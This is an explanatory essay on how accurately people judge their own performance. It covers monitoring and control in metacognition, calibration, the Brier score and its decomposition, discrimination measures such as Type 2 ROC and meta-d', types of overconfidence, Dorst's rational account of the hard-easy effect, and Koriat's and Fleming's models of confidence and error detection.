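# How accurately an agent judges its own performance, and what follows for effort and error correction

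## Succeeding, judging that one succeeds, and judging that judgement

A self-assessment is an agent's judgement of how well it has done, is doing or will do at a task. A learner driver who feels ready for the test has made one, and so has a doctor who feels sure of a diagnosis. Psychologists study these judgements as part of metacognition, the thinking that monitors or regulates a person's own thinking. Philosophers and economists also study them, because people stop practising or go back over their work according to how well they believe it is going. These beliefs are sometimes wrong, so anyone who relies on them has to ask how far to trust them, which is a different question from whether the work is going well.

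In *Confidence at the limits of human nested cognition*, Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues (2022) describe a student who expects to pass an exam but fails it. They argue that the student needs to study more but would also benefit from understanding why the confidence was misplaced, which requires judging the confidence itself. The score is a fact about performance, and the expectation of passing is a self-assessment. How much the student trusts that expectation is a second-order judgement, which is a judgement of how accurate a self-assessment is.

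Researchers can separately record performance, a person's estimate of it, and their confidence in that estimate. In *Metacognitive awareness as measured by second-order judgements*, Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2020) asked Dutch students who had just sat an exam to estimate their grade on a ten-point scale, then rate their confidence in the estimate from one to five. Suppose two students each earn a 5 and estimate a 7, but one rates their confidence at five and the other at one. Both overestimated their grade by two points, but only the less confident student sees a reason to check the estimate before acting on it.

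A person can trust their self-assessment without being optimistic about their performance. Someone who has guessed at a question may feel very unsure of the answer and be quite certain that they are right to be unsure. As Recht and colleagues point out, an observer may be unsure of what they saw because they had too little evidence, in which case gathering more will help, or because their senses are noisy, in which case it will not. To choose between looking again and giving up, the observer also has to judge why their confidence is low.

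### Four combinations

An agent has either reached its goal or not, and it believes either that it has or that it has not. If we ignore trust for now and assume the agent stops when it believes it has succeeded and carries on otherwise, there are four possible results.

| | Believes it has succeeded | Believes it has not |
|---|---|---|
| **Has succeeded** | Stops, rightly | Goes on working and wastes the effort |
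| **Has not succeeded** | Stops too early | Keeps working, rightly |

*Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2023) describes a student who wrongly believes their shaky knowledge is secure, stops studying to go out with friends, and gets a nasty shock on the day of the exam. The opposite mistake, continuing to study when already prepared, attracts less notice because the student passes and nobody asks how many evenings of study were unnecessary. It is easier for the student to discover, though, because further study keeps providing evidence of being ready, such as practice papers that go well. A student who stops too early may get no more evidence until the results arrive.

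An agent stops working when the level it believes it has reached, *a*, is at least its goal, *g*. If its actual level is *s*, it stops too early when *s* < *g* ≤ *a* and wastes effort when *a* < *g* ≤ *s*. An error in self-assessment therefore does damage when the goal lies between the actual level and the believed one. With a pass mark of 60, a student who is at 80 but believes she is at 95 is right to stop despite an error of 15 points, while a student who is at 58 but believes he is at 62 stops too early and fails because of an error of 4 points. So a good decision is weak evidence of accurate self-assessment, and a small error can cause a bad decision.

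The table assumes that an agent who believes it is failing keeps trying, but people often give up instead. Economists in particular have studied how confidence affects effort.

### The object level and the meta level

In the stopping rule above, the agent compares the goal with its belief about the facts, never with the facts themselves. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) gives the standard account of why this must be so. It divides mental processes into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which contains a running model of how the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to that model. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta level starts, continues, changes or ends what the object level does. The object level has no model of the meta level. Control depends on monitoring because it brings back no information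 of its own (telling oneself to keep studying does not reveal whether the studying works). Monitoring can exist without control, as it would for a time traveller who could watch history but not affect it.

In this framework, a student learning a list of items works in a loop. The student first sets a target, which Nelson and Narens call the norm of study. It is how easily an item should come to mind in the test, plus a margin for forgetting before then. After some study, the student judges how well they now know the item, and their actual mastery affects what they do next only through this judgement. They stop if the judged mastery reaches the norm; otherwise they allot more time, pick a method, study again and make a fresh judgement.

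The gap between judged and actual mastery can be wide. Nelson and Narens report a 1988 experiment in which people studied each item at their own pace and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall it on a test. They recalled 49 per cent. However, each person had only one period of study per item, and Nelson and Narens note that the result would have to be reconciled with the fact that people routinely learn things to mastery. The experiment shows how wrong a decision to stop studying can be in a single sitting, but it is a poor guide to what happens over weeks of revision.

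The framework is useful here because Nelson and Narens propose to examine people's reports about their own minds as a specialist in optics examines a telescope, to learn both what it shows correctly and how it distorts. An early astronomer might instead have assumed that the telescope gave a perfectly valid view of the sky. They add that a distorted report still matters a great deal, because the person may be acting on it. An agent that asks whether its self-assessments are any good is likewise examining its only means of observing itself.

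Nelson and Narens allowed for more than two levels but did not need them. A second-order judgement would belong to a third level, and its object would be the monitoring. Their scheme has since spread from memory to other fields. *Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition* (Zheng, Recht and Rahnev, 2023) describes its popularity in the study of perception, along with a rival view in which a single system produces both the answer and the confidence in it. The distinctions drawn so far hold on either view, since an answer and a judgement about it can each be right or wrong whatever machinery produces them.

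### One judgement and many

A single self-assessment can be right by luck. A student who tosses a coin to predict whether they will pass an exam has an even chance of being right, and one who always expects to pass will be right whenever the exam is easy. The problem is clearer when confidence is stated as a probability, because a 70 per cent chance of being right is consistent with both a right answer and a wrong one.

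Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence, therefore belongs to a set of judgements and never to one. Fleming accordingly defines bias, the tendency to be too confident or not confident enough, by comparison with long-run performance. The set has to be fairly large. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person gives ten answers, each with 70 per cent confidence, and that the answers are independent of one another. They will still get five or fewer right about 15 per cent of the time. Over a hundred such answers, fifty or fewer right would turn up less than once in ten thousand tries. Half right out of ten is no ground for complaint about the person's confidence; half right out of a hundred is a very strong one. (Calibration also leaves out something important, which is whether confidence separates a person's right answers from their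 wrong ones. That is discrimination, and it needs its own measure.)

If the student who failed had been 90 per cent sure of passing, they may still have judged their chances well, since one in ten such exams should end in failure. Recht and colleagues stipulate that their student's confidence was miscalibrated, but a real student could not conclude this from one failed exam. They would need to compare a record of their forecasts with the results.

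How fast such a record builds up depends on whether the judgements are local, about one answer, or global, about a whole test, skill or ability. An exam of fifty questions yields fifty checkable local judgements but only one global judgement, so a student may learn in an afternoon how far to trust their confidence in single answers but need years to learn the same about their grade forecasts. Fleming observes that most research on confidence has studied local judgements, that social and clinical psychologists have separately studied people's broad beliefs about their abilities, and that little is known about how one shapes the other. Applying findings about confidence in single answers to these broader beliefs therefore requires further evidence.

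People can also judge their performance at different times. Before learning starts, a student can predict which topics will be hard. During or after study, they can predict whether they will still remember in the exam what they recall now, or whether they would recognise a name they can't recall. Once they have given an answer, they can judge how confident they are in it. Nelson and Narens report that the three kinds of prediction are not highly correlated with one another, and suggest that they may reflect different aspects of memory. A prediction made a week before the exam can still change how much the student studies, while doubt about a written answer can lead them to change it before they hand in the paper.

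### Sosa's archer

Philosophers have also addressed the problem of luck. In *Knowing full well*, Sosa (2009) treats belief as a kind of performance, like an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shot with skill, and apt if it hit because of that skill. A skilled shot that one gust blows off course and another blows back onto the target is accurate and adroit but not apt. Psychologists deal with luck by counting many cases, whereas Sosa asks what produced the success in a single case, which nobody can tell just from seeing that the arrow hit.

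Sosa then also assesses the choice of shot, since his archer, Diana, is hunting and must decide which shots to take. In *the virtue epistemologist*, an interview with Marshall, he imagines her taking a "long shot in the dark while drunk". Even if exceptional skill makes the arrow hit, so that the shot is apt, it was too risky and she chose it poorly. According to a review of Sosa's 2011 book, *Knowing Full Well*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a fully successful shot must also result sufficiently from her own assessment of her chances. Sosa says the same of belief. A thinker has to judge whether to form a belief or suspend judgement, much as Diana has to judge whether to shoot.

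Diana's estimate of her chances is a local self-assessment, made beforehand. She would go on to make a second-order judgement if she thought that drink impairs a person's sense of distance as well as their aim, and that her feeling of being in range was therefore unreliable tonight.

### Two ways of counting

The review of a later book by Sosa, *Epistemic Explanations*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Diana's skill in choosing shots as a second-order competence, but two bodies of research use "second-order" for different things. Perception researchers start counting at the task. Recht and colleagues call the answer first-order, confidence in the answer second-order, and a judgement of that confidence third-order; Zheng and colleagues write Type 1, Type 2 and Type 3. Educational psychologists start counting one step later. Nederhand and colleagues use "second-order judgement"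 to mean confidence in an estimate of one's grade, which they distinguish from confidence in an answer. The educational usage applies from here on.

| In the exam example | Term from here on | Perception researchers' term |
|---|---|---|
| The answers, and the score they earn | Performance | First-order, or Type 1 |
| "I will pass" | Self-assessment | Second-order, or Type 2 |
| "My forecasts of passing are usually right" | Second-order judgement | Third-order, or Type 3 |

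Sosa's count agrees with the perception researchers', so Diana's second-order competence is, in the terms of the middle column, skill at self-assessment.

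## Measuring the accuracy of a self-assessment

A long record of judgements shows how far to trust a person's confidence, but different ways of scoring that record can lead to different conclusions about who judged better. Suppose two students answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and state their confidence in each answer. Student A is 90 per cent confident in 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 60 per cent confident in the other 50, of which 25 are right. Student B is 60 per cent confident in every answer. Both students get 60 answers right, so any difference between their self-assessment scores must come from their stated confidence.

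### Bias and the calibration curve

Bias is average confidence minus the share of answers that are right. A's average confidence is 75 per cent and 60 per cent of A's answers are right, so A's bias is +15 points. B's bias is zero.

Because bias is an average, errors in opposite directions cancel out. A student who got 30 of 50 answers right at 90 per cent confidence and 45 of 50 right at 60 per cent would have zero bias, even though their confidence was 30 points off at both levels. A calibration curve shows these errors because it plots the share of right answers at each level of confidence. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal. A's curve has two points, 70 per cent right at 90 per cent confidence and 50 per cent right at 60 per cent confidence, both below the diagonal. B's curve is a single point on the diagonal.

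Each point is based on only part of the record, so luck affects it more than it affects the overall bias. If each answer A rated at 60 per cent really had a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, A would still get 25 or fewer of the 50 right about one time in ten. If the 90 per cent ratings were equally accurate, A would get 35 or fewer right less than one time in a thousand. A's record is therefore strong evidence of overconfidence at 90 per cent but weak evidence of it at 60 per cent.

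### The Brier score

The Brier score summarises the whole record in one number, the average of (*c* − *o*)² across all answers. Here *c* is the confidence in an answer, as a fraction, and *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. At 90 per cent confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60 per cent, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. A's hundred answers total 25.5, for a score of 0.255, and B's total 24, for a score of 0.24.

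The reason for squaring the gap is that it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a student believes an answer has a chance *p* of being right but reports *q*. The penalty the student should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Williams and Pettigrew, in an essay on their paper *Consequences of Calibration*, explain why it matters to anyone who keeps track records: under any other rule, a forecaster may do better by reporting something they do not believe. The Brier score itself began as a way of measuring the success of weather forecasts.

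The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty is *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of all answers that are right. Here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both students, whatever confidence they state. Calibration error is the squared gap between confidence and the share right at each confidence level, averaged over the answers. For A it is ½(0.9 − 0.7)² + ½(0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.025. Resolution is the squared gap between the share right at each level and the share right overall, averaged in the same way. For A it is ½(0.7 − 0.6)² + ½(0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01. Resolution lowers the score because it measures how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones.

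| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Share right | 60% | 60% |
| Bias | +15 points | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Calibration error | 0.025 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.01 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.255 | 0.24 |

B has the better score, but B's confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. If each student had time to recheck 50 answers, A could choose the 50 A was least sure of and would find 25 of the 40 mistakes, while B would have to choose at random and would find 20 on average.

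A's fault is also easier to correct. If A had reported 70 per cent instead of 90, and 50 instead of 60, the calibration error would have been zero and the score would have been 0.23, better than B's. The same correction would help on the next test only if the pattern held. B can't fix its fault this way, because any number that replaced 60 per cent would apply to right and wrong answers alike.

The uncertainty term makes the Brier score a poor way to compare how well people of different abilities assess themselves. A student who gets 95 per cent of answers right and says 95 per cent every time scores 0.0475, much better than both A and B, but knows no more than B about which answers are wrong.

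### Discrimination

To measure discrimination alone, researchers calculate how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Pairing each of A's right answers with each of its wrong answers gives 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 875 pairs, the wrong answer does in 375, and the other 1,150 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives A a score of 1,450 out of 2,400, or 0.60. B's pairs are all ties, so B scores 0.50, the same as randomly assigned confidence would score on average.

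This number is the area under the Type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. "Type 2" is perception researchers' term for self-assessment. For each level of confidence, the curve plots the share of right answers given at least that confidence against the share of wrong ones. A was 90 per cent confident in 58 per cent of its right answers and 38 per cent of its wrong ones, and the area under the line through that point is 0.60. Relabelling A's 90s as 70s and 50s as 60s would leave the area unchanged, because only the order of the confidence levels matters.

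The area has a weakness too, because it tends to be larger for people who are better at the task. In signal detection theory, the standard model of simple decisions, each question produces a noisy signal. The person answers "true" or "false" according to which side of a threshold the signal falls on, and is more confident the further it falls from the threshold. The strength of the signal relative to the noise is *d′* ("d-prime"), which measures skill at the task. When *d′* is large, right answers mostly come from signals far from the threshold and mistakes mostly come from signals close to it, so confidence separates them easily. Two people who both use the signal perfectly to set their confidence judge their own answers equally well given the information they have, but in this model one who gets 60 per cent right has an area of about 0.58, and one who gets 84 per cent right has an area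 of about 0.80.

Researchers correct for this with meta-*d′*, which Fleming describes as the level of task performance that would have produced the observed confidence ratings if the model were true. Dividing meta-*d′* by the person's actual *d′* gives the M-ratio. Both of the perfect judges just described have an M-ratio of 1, because their confidence is as informative as their skill allows. If a person's ratio is 0.5, their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as the model predicts for someone with half their *d′*.

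For Student A, assuming no preference for "true" or "false", *d′* is about 0.51 and meta-*d′* about 0.88, so the ratio is about 1.7. A's confidence ratings seem to reflect more knowledge than A used in answering. One likely explanation is that the model assumes all the questions are equally hard, whereas a general-knowledge quiz mixes facts a student half remembers with others they can only guess at. A student who can tell these apart can better judge which answers are likely to be right, and the model doesn't account for this. The ratio is therefore easier to interpret in perception experiments, where the experimenter can hold difficulty constant, than in an exam.

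Even in the laboratory, the ratio may not be fully independent of performance and bias. Fleming notes that two 2021 papers, one by Guggenmos and one by Xue and colleagues, challenged the assumption that it is. Other researchers have tried measures that don't use the signal detection model, such as the mutual information between confidence and accuracy, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

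The precision of these measures also depends on the number of answers. With 100 answers, the 95 per cent range around A's area of 0.60 runs from about 0.51 to 0.70, which is barely enough to distinguish A from someone with no discrimination. Halving the width of that range takes four times as many answers. The M-ratio is less precise because it divides one estimate by another. The range around A's *d′* runs from about 0 to 1, so A's ratio of 1.7 is close to meaningless. A class test can give a fair idea of a student's bias, but it is usually far too short to rank students by how well they discriminate.

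### Why good calibration is not enough

Calibration is easy to understand and measure, but there are good reasons to doubt that people should be rewarded for it directly. Philosophers have disputed whether good calibration vindicates a person's opinions at all, and *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) lists a 1985 paper by Seidenfeld among the contributions to that debate.

A calibration score rewards hedging. Suppose agent A knows that 50 of its 100 answers each have a 70 per cent chance of being right and the other 50 each have a 50 per cent chance. If A reports those figures, chance variation within each group still produces an expected calibration error of 0.0046. If A reports 60 per cent for every answer, chance variation partly averages out over the full hundred and the expected error falls to 0.0023. A therefore halves its expected error by leaving out what it knows about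 the difference between the groups. The Brier score, on which lower is better, favours the honest report, with an expected score of 0.23 against 0.24 for the hedge.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out in a calibration score. A has 35 right out of 50 at 90 per cent confidence. If A then answered 100 very easy questions correctly, but with only 90 per cent confidence in each answer, the total would be 135 right out of 150, which is exactly 90 per cent. The curve would look perfect at that level, although A would have been overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones.

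A person's expectation of being well calibrated doesn't help show whether they are. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that anyone whose probabilities are coherent expects to be well calibrated, so two coherent forecasters will both expect it even if they disagree about everything.

Calibration still has a place in the theory of accuracy. Williams and Pettigrew borrow an example from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Someone has a tray of *m* toadstools, *k* of them wholesome, and cannot tell which. If they must give every toadstool the same probability of being wholesome, the best probability is *k*/*m*. Student B is in this position, with 60 right answers in place of the wholesome toadstools. Williams and Pettigrew prove that a measure of accuracy comes from a strictly proper scoring rule exactly when it agrees with Ramsey here, adds up over separate judgements and varies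 continuously with the probability. So 60 per cent is the best B can do while treating all the answers alike, and a student who can tell some of them apart can do better.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

So far, overconfidence has meant a positive bias. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), argue that researchers have used the word for three errors that need not occur together. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student who got three questions right believes they got five. Overplacement is wrongly thinking one did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. When people give ranges that they are 90 per cent sure contain a figure, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

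The usual experiment asks people how confident they are in single answers, and it cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Moore and Healy found that about 74 per cent of studies of overestimation used this method. Student A, who was tested this way, expected about 75 right answers and got 60, which is overestimation. A was also too sure of each answer, which is overprecision, but with two options these are the same mistake. An experiment can separate them only if people can be too sure that they did badly. True-or-false questions don't allow this, because being too sure that "true" is wrong means being too sure that "false" is right.

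Moore and Healy gave 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University 18 ten-question quizzes, a third of them easy, a third medium and a third hard. After each quiz, before learning the result, participants gave a probability for every total score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. A participant who was certain of scoring 3 but scored 5 would show both underestimation and overprecision. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters paid two dollars for each set of probabilities, minus the Brier penalty summed over the eleven possible scores.

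Participants overestimated their scores on the hard quizzes and slightly underestimated them on the easy ones. On average, they scored 0.71 on the hard quizzes and believed they had scored 1.50, while on the easy quizzes they scored 8.86 and believed they had scored 8.64. Their estimates for the medium quizzes were almost exactly right.

Moore and Healy explain this without supposing that anyone is vain. Someone who has just finished a quiz has an expectation from before it, *m*, and a gut feeling about how it went, *y*. The gut feeling is right on average but imprecise, so a sensible estimate lies between the two:

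estimated score = *wm* + (1 − *w*)*y*.

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the gut feeling is less precise. A student who feels they got everything right suspects some trick questions and lowers their estimate a little, while one who feels they got everything wrong raises it. The averages for the easy and hard quizzes fit this formula if *m* is about 7 out of 10 and *w* is about one-eighth. With those values, the formula predicts a belief of about 6.1 on the medium quizzes, and participants' actual belief was 5.93.

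People know even less about how others did than about how they did themselves, so they keep their estimates of others closer to their prior expectation. After an easy quiz, this makes them underestimate others by more than they underestimate themselves, and they conclude that they did better than others. After a hard quiz, they conclude that they did worse. Moore and Healy found this pattern, and it fits earlier results. In a study they cite, the average student gave themselves a 6 per cent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon, although the quiz would be just as hard for the opponent. Overestimation therefore tends to appear on hard tasks and overplacement on easy ones, so evidence of one should not be taken as evidence of the other.

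The theory barely addresses overprecision, which Moore and Healy found to be the most persistent of the three errors. Their predictions assume only that people's estimates fall somewhere between what they expected and what they experienced, not that people weigh evidence perfectly.

### The hard-easy effect

The same pattern appears when people state their confidence in single answers. They tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Dorst asked 200 Americans which of two cities, drawn at random from the country's twenty largest, had the larger population. On the questions that fewer than 75 per cent of participants got right, average confidence was 75.1 per cent, but 45.2 per cent of answers were right. On the easier questions, average confidence was 84.7 per cent, and 92.1 per cent of answers were right.

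Many psychologists have taken this as evidence that people irrationally fail to adjust for difficulty. Dorst objects that their experiments measure how confident people are and how often they are right, but not how confident they should be given their evidence. To conclude that people are irrational, a researcher must assume that rational confidence would match the share of right answers, but it often would not.

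His clearest example is an urn of 100 misprinted coins, of which 60 have two heads and 40 have two tails. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. For each toss, a person who knows all this should be 60 per cent confident of heads. But either all ten tosses will land heads or none will, so the share of right answers at 60 per cent confidence must be 100 per cent or zero. The person is certain to be miscalibrated even though they have done nothing wrong. Their Brier score will be 0.16 or 0.36, and the split into three parts attributes the whole penalty to calibration error. Before the draw, the expected score is 0.24, the same as Student B's.

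The usual inference fails in the urn case because the ten judgements are either all right or all wrong. Dorst identifies two conditions under which the inference works. The researcher must have no information that would justify departing from the confidence the person's evidence supports, and must be able to treat the person's answers as independent once that level of confidence is fixed. Suppose someone gives 50 answers at 80 per cent confidence, and a researcher begins by thinking it equally likely that their evidence supports an average confidence of 60 per cent, 61 per cent and so on up to 99. If both conditions hold and the researcher learns that 70 per cent of the answers were right, the probability that the evidence supported less than 75 per cent should rise from 37.5 to 78 per cent, which is good evidence of irrational overconfidence.

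Dorst argues that ordinary studies break the first condition because researchers also learn how many answers were right on the whole test, which the person did not know when answering. If this total shows that the test was unexpectedly hard, the researcher should expect even warranted confidence to turn out too high. If it should lower the researcher's expectations by 10 points, for example, the same 70 per cent of right answers reduces the probability of substantial overconfidence from 37.5 to 22 per cent.

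Dorst estimated the size of this effect by simulating a perfect judge who predicts the flips of coins with different biases and knows the exact bias of each. Her confidence matched her results over all the simulated tests, but not on tests grouped by score. Her average confidence was 72.7 per cent on tests where she got 60 per cent right, and 77 per cent where she got 90 per cent right. Low scores come partly from weakly biased coins, which she takes into account in her confidence, and partly from bad luck, which she can't predict. Student A, with 60 per cent right and 75 per cent confidence, is only slightly more overconfident than the perfect judge was on tests with the same score.

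The choice of questions can have a similar effect. *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst, 2020), an earlier draft of the argument, describes how to make anyone look overconfident by taking questions on which a rational person would be well calibrated and removing those they would get right. Dorst had done something close to this when he wrote an informal quiz by thinking of questions and discarding those he guessed correctly. The people who took it were 64 per cent confident on average and got 44 per cent right.

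### How much the argument excuses

The best reply to Dorst is that ten tosses of one coin in the urn example count a single judgement ten times. If someone drew a new coin from the urn for each toss, about 60 per cent of the tosses would land heads, and a person who said 60 per cent would be well calibrated. Bad luck and misleading evidence should likewise average out over enough unrelated subjects. If people stayed overconfident across many subjects, on questions nobody had selected for difficulty, the urn example would not excuse their overconfidence.

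In the simulations, bad luck of this kind is far too rare to explain low scores on ordinary hard quizzes. In the 2020 draft, Dorst reports that only about 0.06 per cent of the simple simulated tests had as few as 60 per cent right answers. Participants in his own study got only 45.2 per cent of the hard questions right, yet just 183 of 8 million simulated tests had 51.5 per cent or fewer right answers. The perfect judge's calibration curve was also steeper than the participants', so a rise in their confidence signalled a smaller rise in accuracy than it should have. Dorst accepts that they fell well short of perfect rationality by that standard, though not as far as a comparison with the diagonal would suggest.

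He got a closer match by adding random error to the judge's confidence and assuming that a person's evidence about a whole subject can be misleading, as it would be for a student with an outdated geography textbook. That is plausible for a quiz about cities, but he adjusted this version to fit the data after seeing the results, and he advises readers to take the comparison "with several grains of salt". A model with adjustable amounts of error and misleading evidence can fit many calibration curves, including some that irrational people produce.

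Overprecision is harder for Dorst to explain because it is so persistent. Dorst points out that a 90 per cent range for the length of the Amazon combines two claims, that the river is at least one length and that it is at most another, each held with 95 per cent confidence. If only 75 per cent of such claims are true on a hard test, the range will miss half the time, because the true length can be below the range or above it but not both. The narrow ranges may therefore need no explanation beyond the hard-easy effect, but Dorst has to assume that this effect is itself rational. Dorst also suggests that people may offer an informative guess instead of the range they really believe, but granted in an online discussion that there is not yet a theory of when a rational person should switch from guessing to another kind of estimate.

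Some of Dorst's opponents would reject the question. He quotes Kahneman and Tversky's claim that "subjective probability judgments should be calibrated", which makes calibration a standard in its own right rather than evidence about something else. The urn example is evidence against applying that standard to every set of judgements, because the only sensible answer there would fail it. Calibration is still a useful guide to how far to rely on someone's confidence, and Dorst agrees that it shows people how wrong they have been and how to do better. Suppose two students are right only 70 per cent of the time when they feel 90 per cent sure, one because of an outdated textbook and the other because they read too much into a good one. Both should lower their confidence on similar questions. The first also needs a new textbook, but their calibration curves would not show which student that is.

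## How a judgement of success is formed

We can tell the student with the outdated textbook apart from the one who reads too much into a good textbook only by tracing each student's self-assessment from the evidence they start with to the confidence they report.

Some psychologists have held that people inspect their memories directly. On this view, a student who can't recall a name but feels sure of knowing it has detected the name in memory. Koriat, in *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (2018), describes the now widely supported view that people infer how well they know something from cues.

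### Cues to being right

While studying, people judge how well they will remember an item partly by how easily they take it in or bring it to mind. If they can't recall an answer, they judge whether they would recognise it by how familiar the question seems and how much else about the answer they can recall. They are more confident in an answer they have given if it came quickly or if the considerations they thought of agree with one another. They also apply general beliefs about memory. Koriat cites a study by Brewer and colleagues, who found that people's confidence in their memory of a sentence depended mainly on whether they recalled it in full, even for sentences that people tend to misremember.

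People are usually right to rely on these cues, since right answers tend to come faster than wrong ones and the fragments people recall about a missing word are more often right than wrong. In one experiment that Koriat cites, the average gamma correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.68 when people chose between answers to general-knowledge questions and 0.87 when they produced the answer themselves. Gamma is calculated from all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, leaving out ties in confidence. It is the share of pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence minus the share in which the wrong one does. For Student A in the last section, it is (875 − 375)/1,250, or 0.40.

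A cue misleads when something other than knowledge produces it. Psychologists can create false familiarity by asking people to study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and then asking whether "sleep" was on it. Koriat reanalysed an experiment of this type by Kurdi and colleagues. For words that had been on the list, average confidence was 72 when people judged correctly and 54 when they judged wrongly. For strongly related words that had not been on it, average confidence was higher when people were wrong (65) than when they were right (58). Roediger and DeSoto attribute such results to the overlap between the new word and what people remember of the list. The overlap makes people both think they saw the word and feel confident that they did, so they can't use their confidence to detect the mistake.

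### Questions that most people get wrong

*Confidence judgments* (Koriat, 2019) describes the self-consistency model of how people answer questions with two options. A person thinks of considerations one at a time, works out which answer each supports, and chooses the answer with the most support. Their confidence depends on how consistently the considerations supported that answer. People stop searching once several considerations in a row agree, so they also answer faster when the support is consistent.

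Koriat adds that people with similar backgrounds draw on much the same stock of considerations. Suppose the question is whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, and 70 per cent of the considerations that might occur to people favour Sydney, perhaps because they have heard more about it. If everyone thinks of five of these considerations at random and chooses the city that most of them favour, 84 per cent of people will choose Sydney, and on average 77 per cent of their considerations will support that choice. For the 16 per cent who correctly choose Canberra, the average will be only 64 per cent. Those who are right will therefore be less confident than those who are wrong, although everyone followed the same procedure.

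Koriat tested this prediction on 120 students at the University of Haifa. They answered general-knowledge and geography questions, compared the lengths of lines and the areas of shapes, and predicted other people's preferences. They rated their confidence in each answer from 50 to 100 per cent. Koriat matched 62 questions that most students got right with 62 that a similarly large majority got wrong.

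| | Share right | Average confidence of those who were right | Average confidence of those who were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions most students got right** | 68.6% | 71.7% | 64.9% |
| **Questions most students got wrong** | 31.0% | 66.6% | 70.8% |

Average confidence was about 70 per cent on both sets, so the students had a bias of about 1 point on the first and 39 points on the second. Over all 124 questions, the area under the Type 2 ROC curve was 0.52, barely better than for randomly assigned confidence. When Koriat counted the majority's answer as correct, the area rose to 0.59. In a later analysis that left out the predictions of preferences, confidence had a gamma correlation of 0.05 with accuracy and 0.25 with agreement with the majority. A fast response was also a better sign that an answer was popular than that it was true.

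Koriat cites another study in which people's confidence predicted the majority's answer even when they misjudged what the majority would choose, so the students were not simply guessing what others would say. He also found the reversal in all 16 earlier experiments he compiled, five of them from other laboratories, on tasks that included matching foreign words to their meanings and recognising sentences. The reversal doesn't prove that people tally considerations, though, because the theories of Brewer and Sampaio and of Roediger and DeSoto also predict it.

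Koriat concludes that studies find people more confident in their right answers only because the studies use questions that most people get right. That is a fair claim about what confidence tracks, but it could make confidence sound less useful than it is. Koriat had to search for questions that most people get wrong. When he instead drew pairs of European countries at random and asked which was larger, people got about 79 per cent right and the area under the curve was 0.67. If everyday questions are more like these, confidence is a reasonable guide most of the time but fails on the questions where people most need a warning.

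The choice of questions affects bias as well as discrimination, as Dorst argued. Koriat recounts a 1991 experiment in which Gigerenzer and colleagues found strong overconfidence when they chose the questions informally and people answered 53 per cent correctly. The overconfidence disappeared when they drew the questions at random and people answered 72 per cent correctly.

The student with the outdated textbook has the same problem as the people who choose Sydney. The facts the student remembers may all agree because they come from one book, so the student will be confident whether or not the book is right. Recalling five more facts from it would make the student more confident without making the answer more likely to be correct.

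### Noticing one's own mistakes

In Koriat's model, the same considerations determine both the answer and the confidence in it. Because a person chooses the answer those considerations support most, they can be unsure of it but can't conclude that it was wrong. Koriat's confidence scale also started at 50 per cent, so a student who realised they had just made a mistake had no way to report it.

Fleming and Daw, in *Self-evaluation of decision-making* (2017), show what it would take to notice a mistake. In the signal detection model, suppose a stimulus is moving left or right and the signal averages −1 for left and +1 for right, with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold at zero. The observer will be correct 84 per cent of the time. If confidence uses the same signal *x*, the probability that the answer is correct is

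1/(1 + *e*^(−2|*x*|)).

This gives 60 per cent for a signal of 0.2 and 98 per cent for a signal of 2. It never gives less than 50 per cent, because the agent always chooses the answer that the signal favours.

Yet people often notice their mistakes. In simple laboratory tasks, they quickly report pressing the wrong key, and scalp electrodes detect a characteristic change in brain activity around the time of the mistake. One explanation is that evidence continues to arrive after the decision. For example, an observer who answers "right" on a signal of 0.2 may then receive a second signal of −0.9. This brings the total to −0.7 and lowers the probability that "right" was correct from 60 to 20 per cent.

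Fleming and Daw propose a more general explanation, which starts from the case of judging someone else. Suppose one person watches another do the task and has to say how likely each answer is to be correct. The watcher has their own view of the stimulus, knows which answer the other person gave, and has some idea of how reliable that person is and how far the two of them tend to make the same mistakes. Fleming and Daw suggest that people judge their own answers in the same way. One signal produces the answer and a second, partly separate signal informs confidence. The person doesn't have direct access to the first signal and has to infer it from the second and from what they did. (Fleming and Daw call this a second-order model, following the perception researchers' way of counting.)

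In this model, a person's own answer is evidence about the world. Suppose both signals are equally noisy and the second is exactly zero, so it favours neither direction. If the signals are independent, confidence should be 84 per cent, the person's usual success rate. If their correlation is 0.6, confidence should be 69 per cent, because the answer adds less to the information the second signal already provides. As the correlation approaches 1, confidence approaches 50 per cent.

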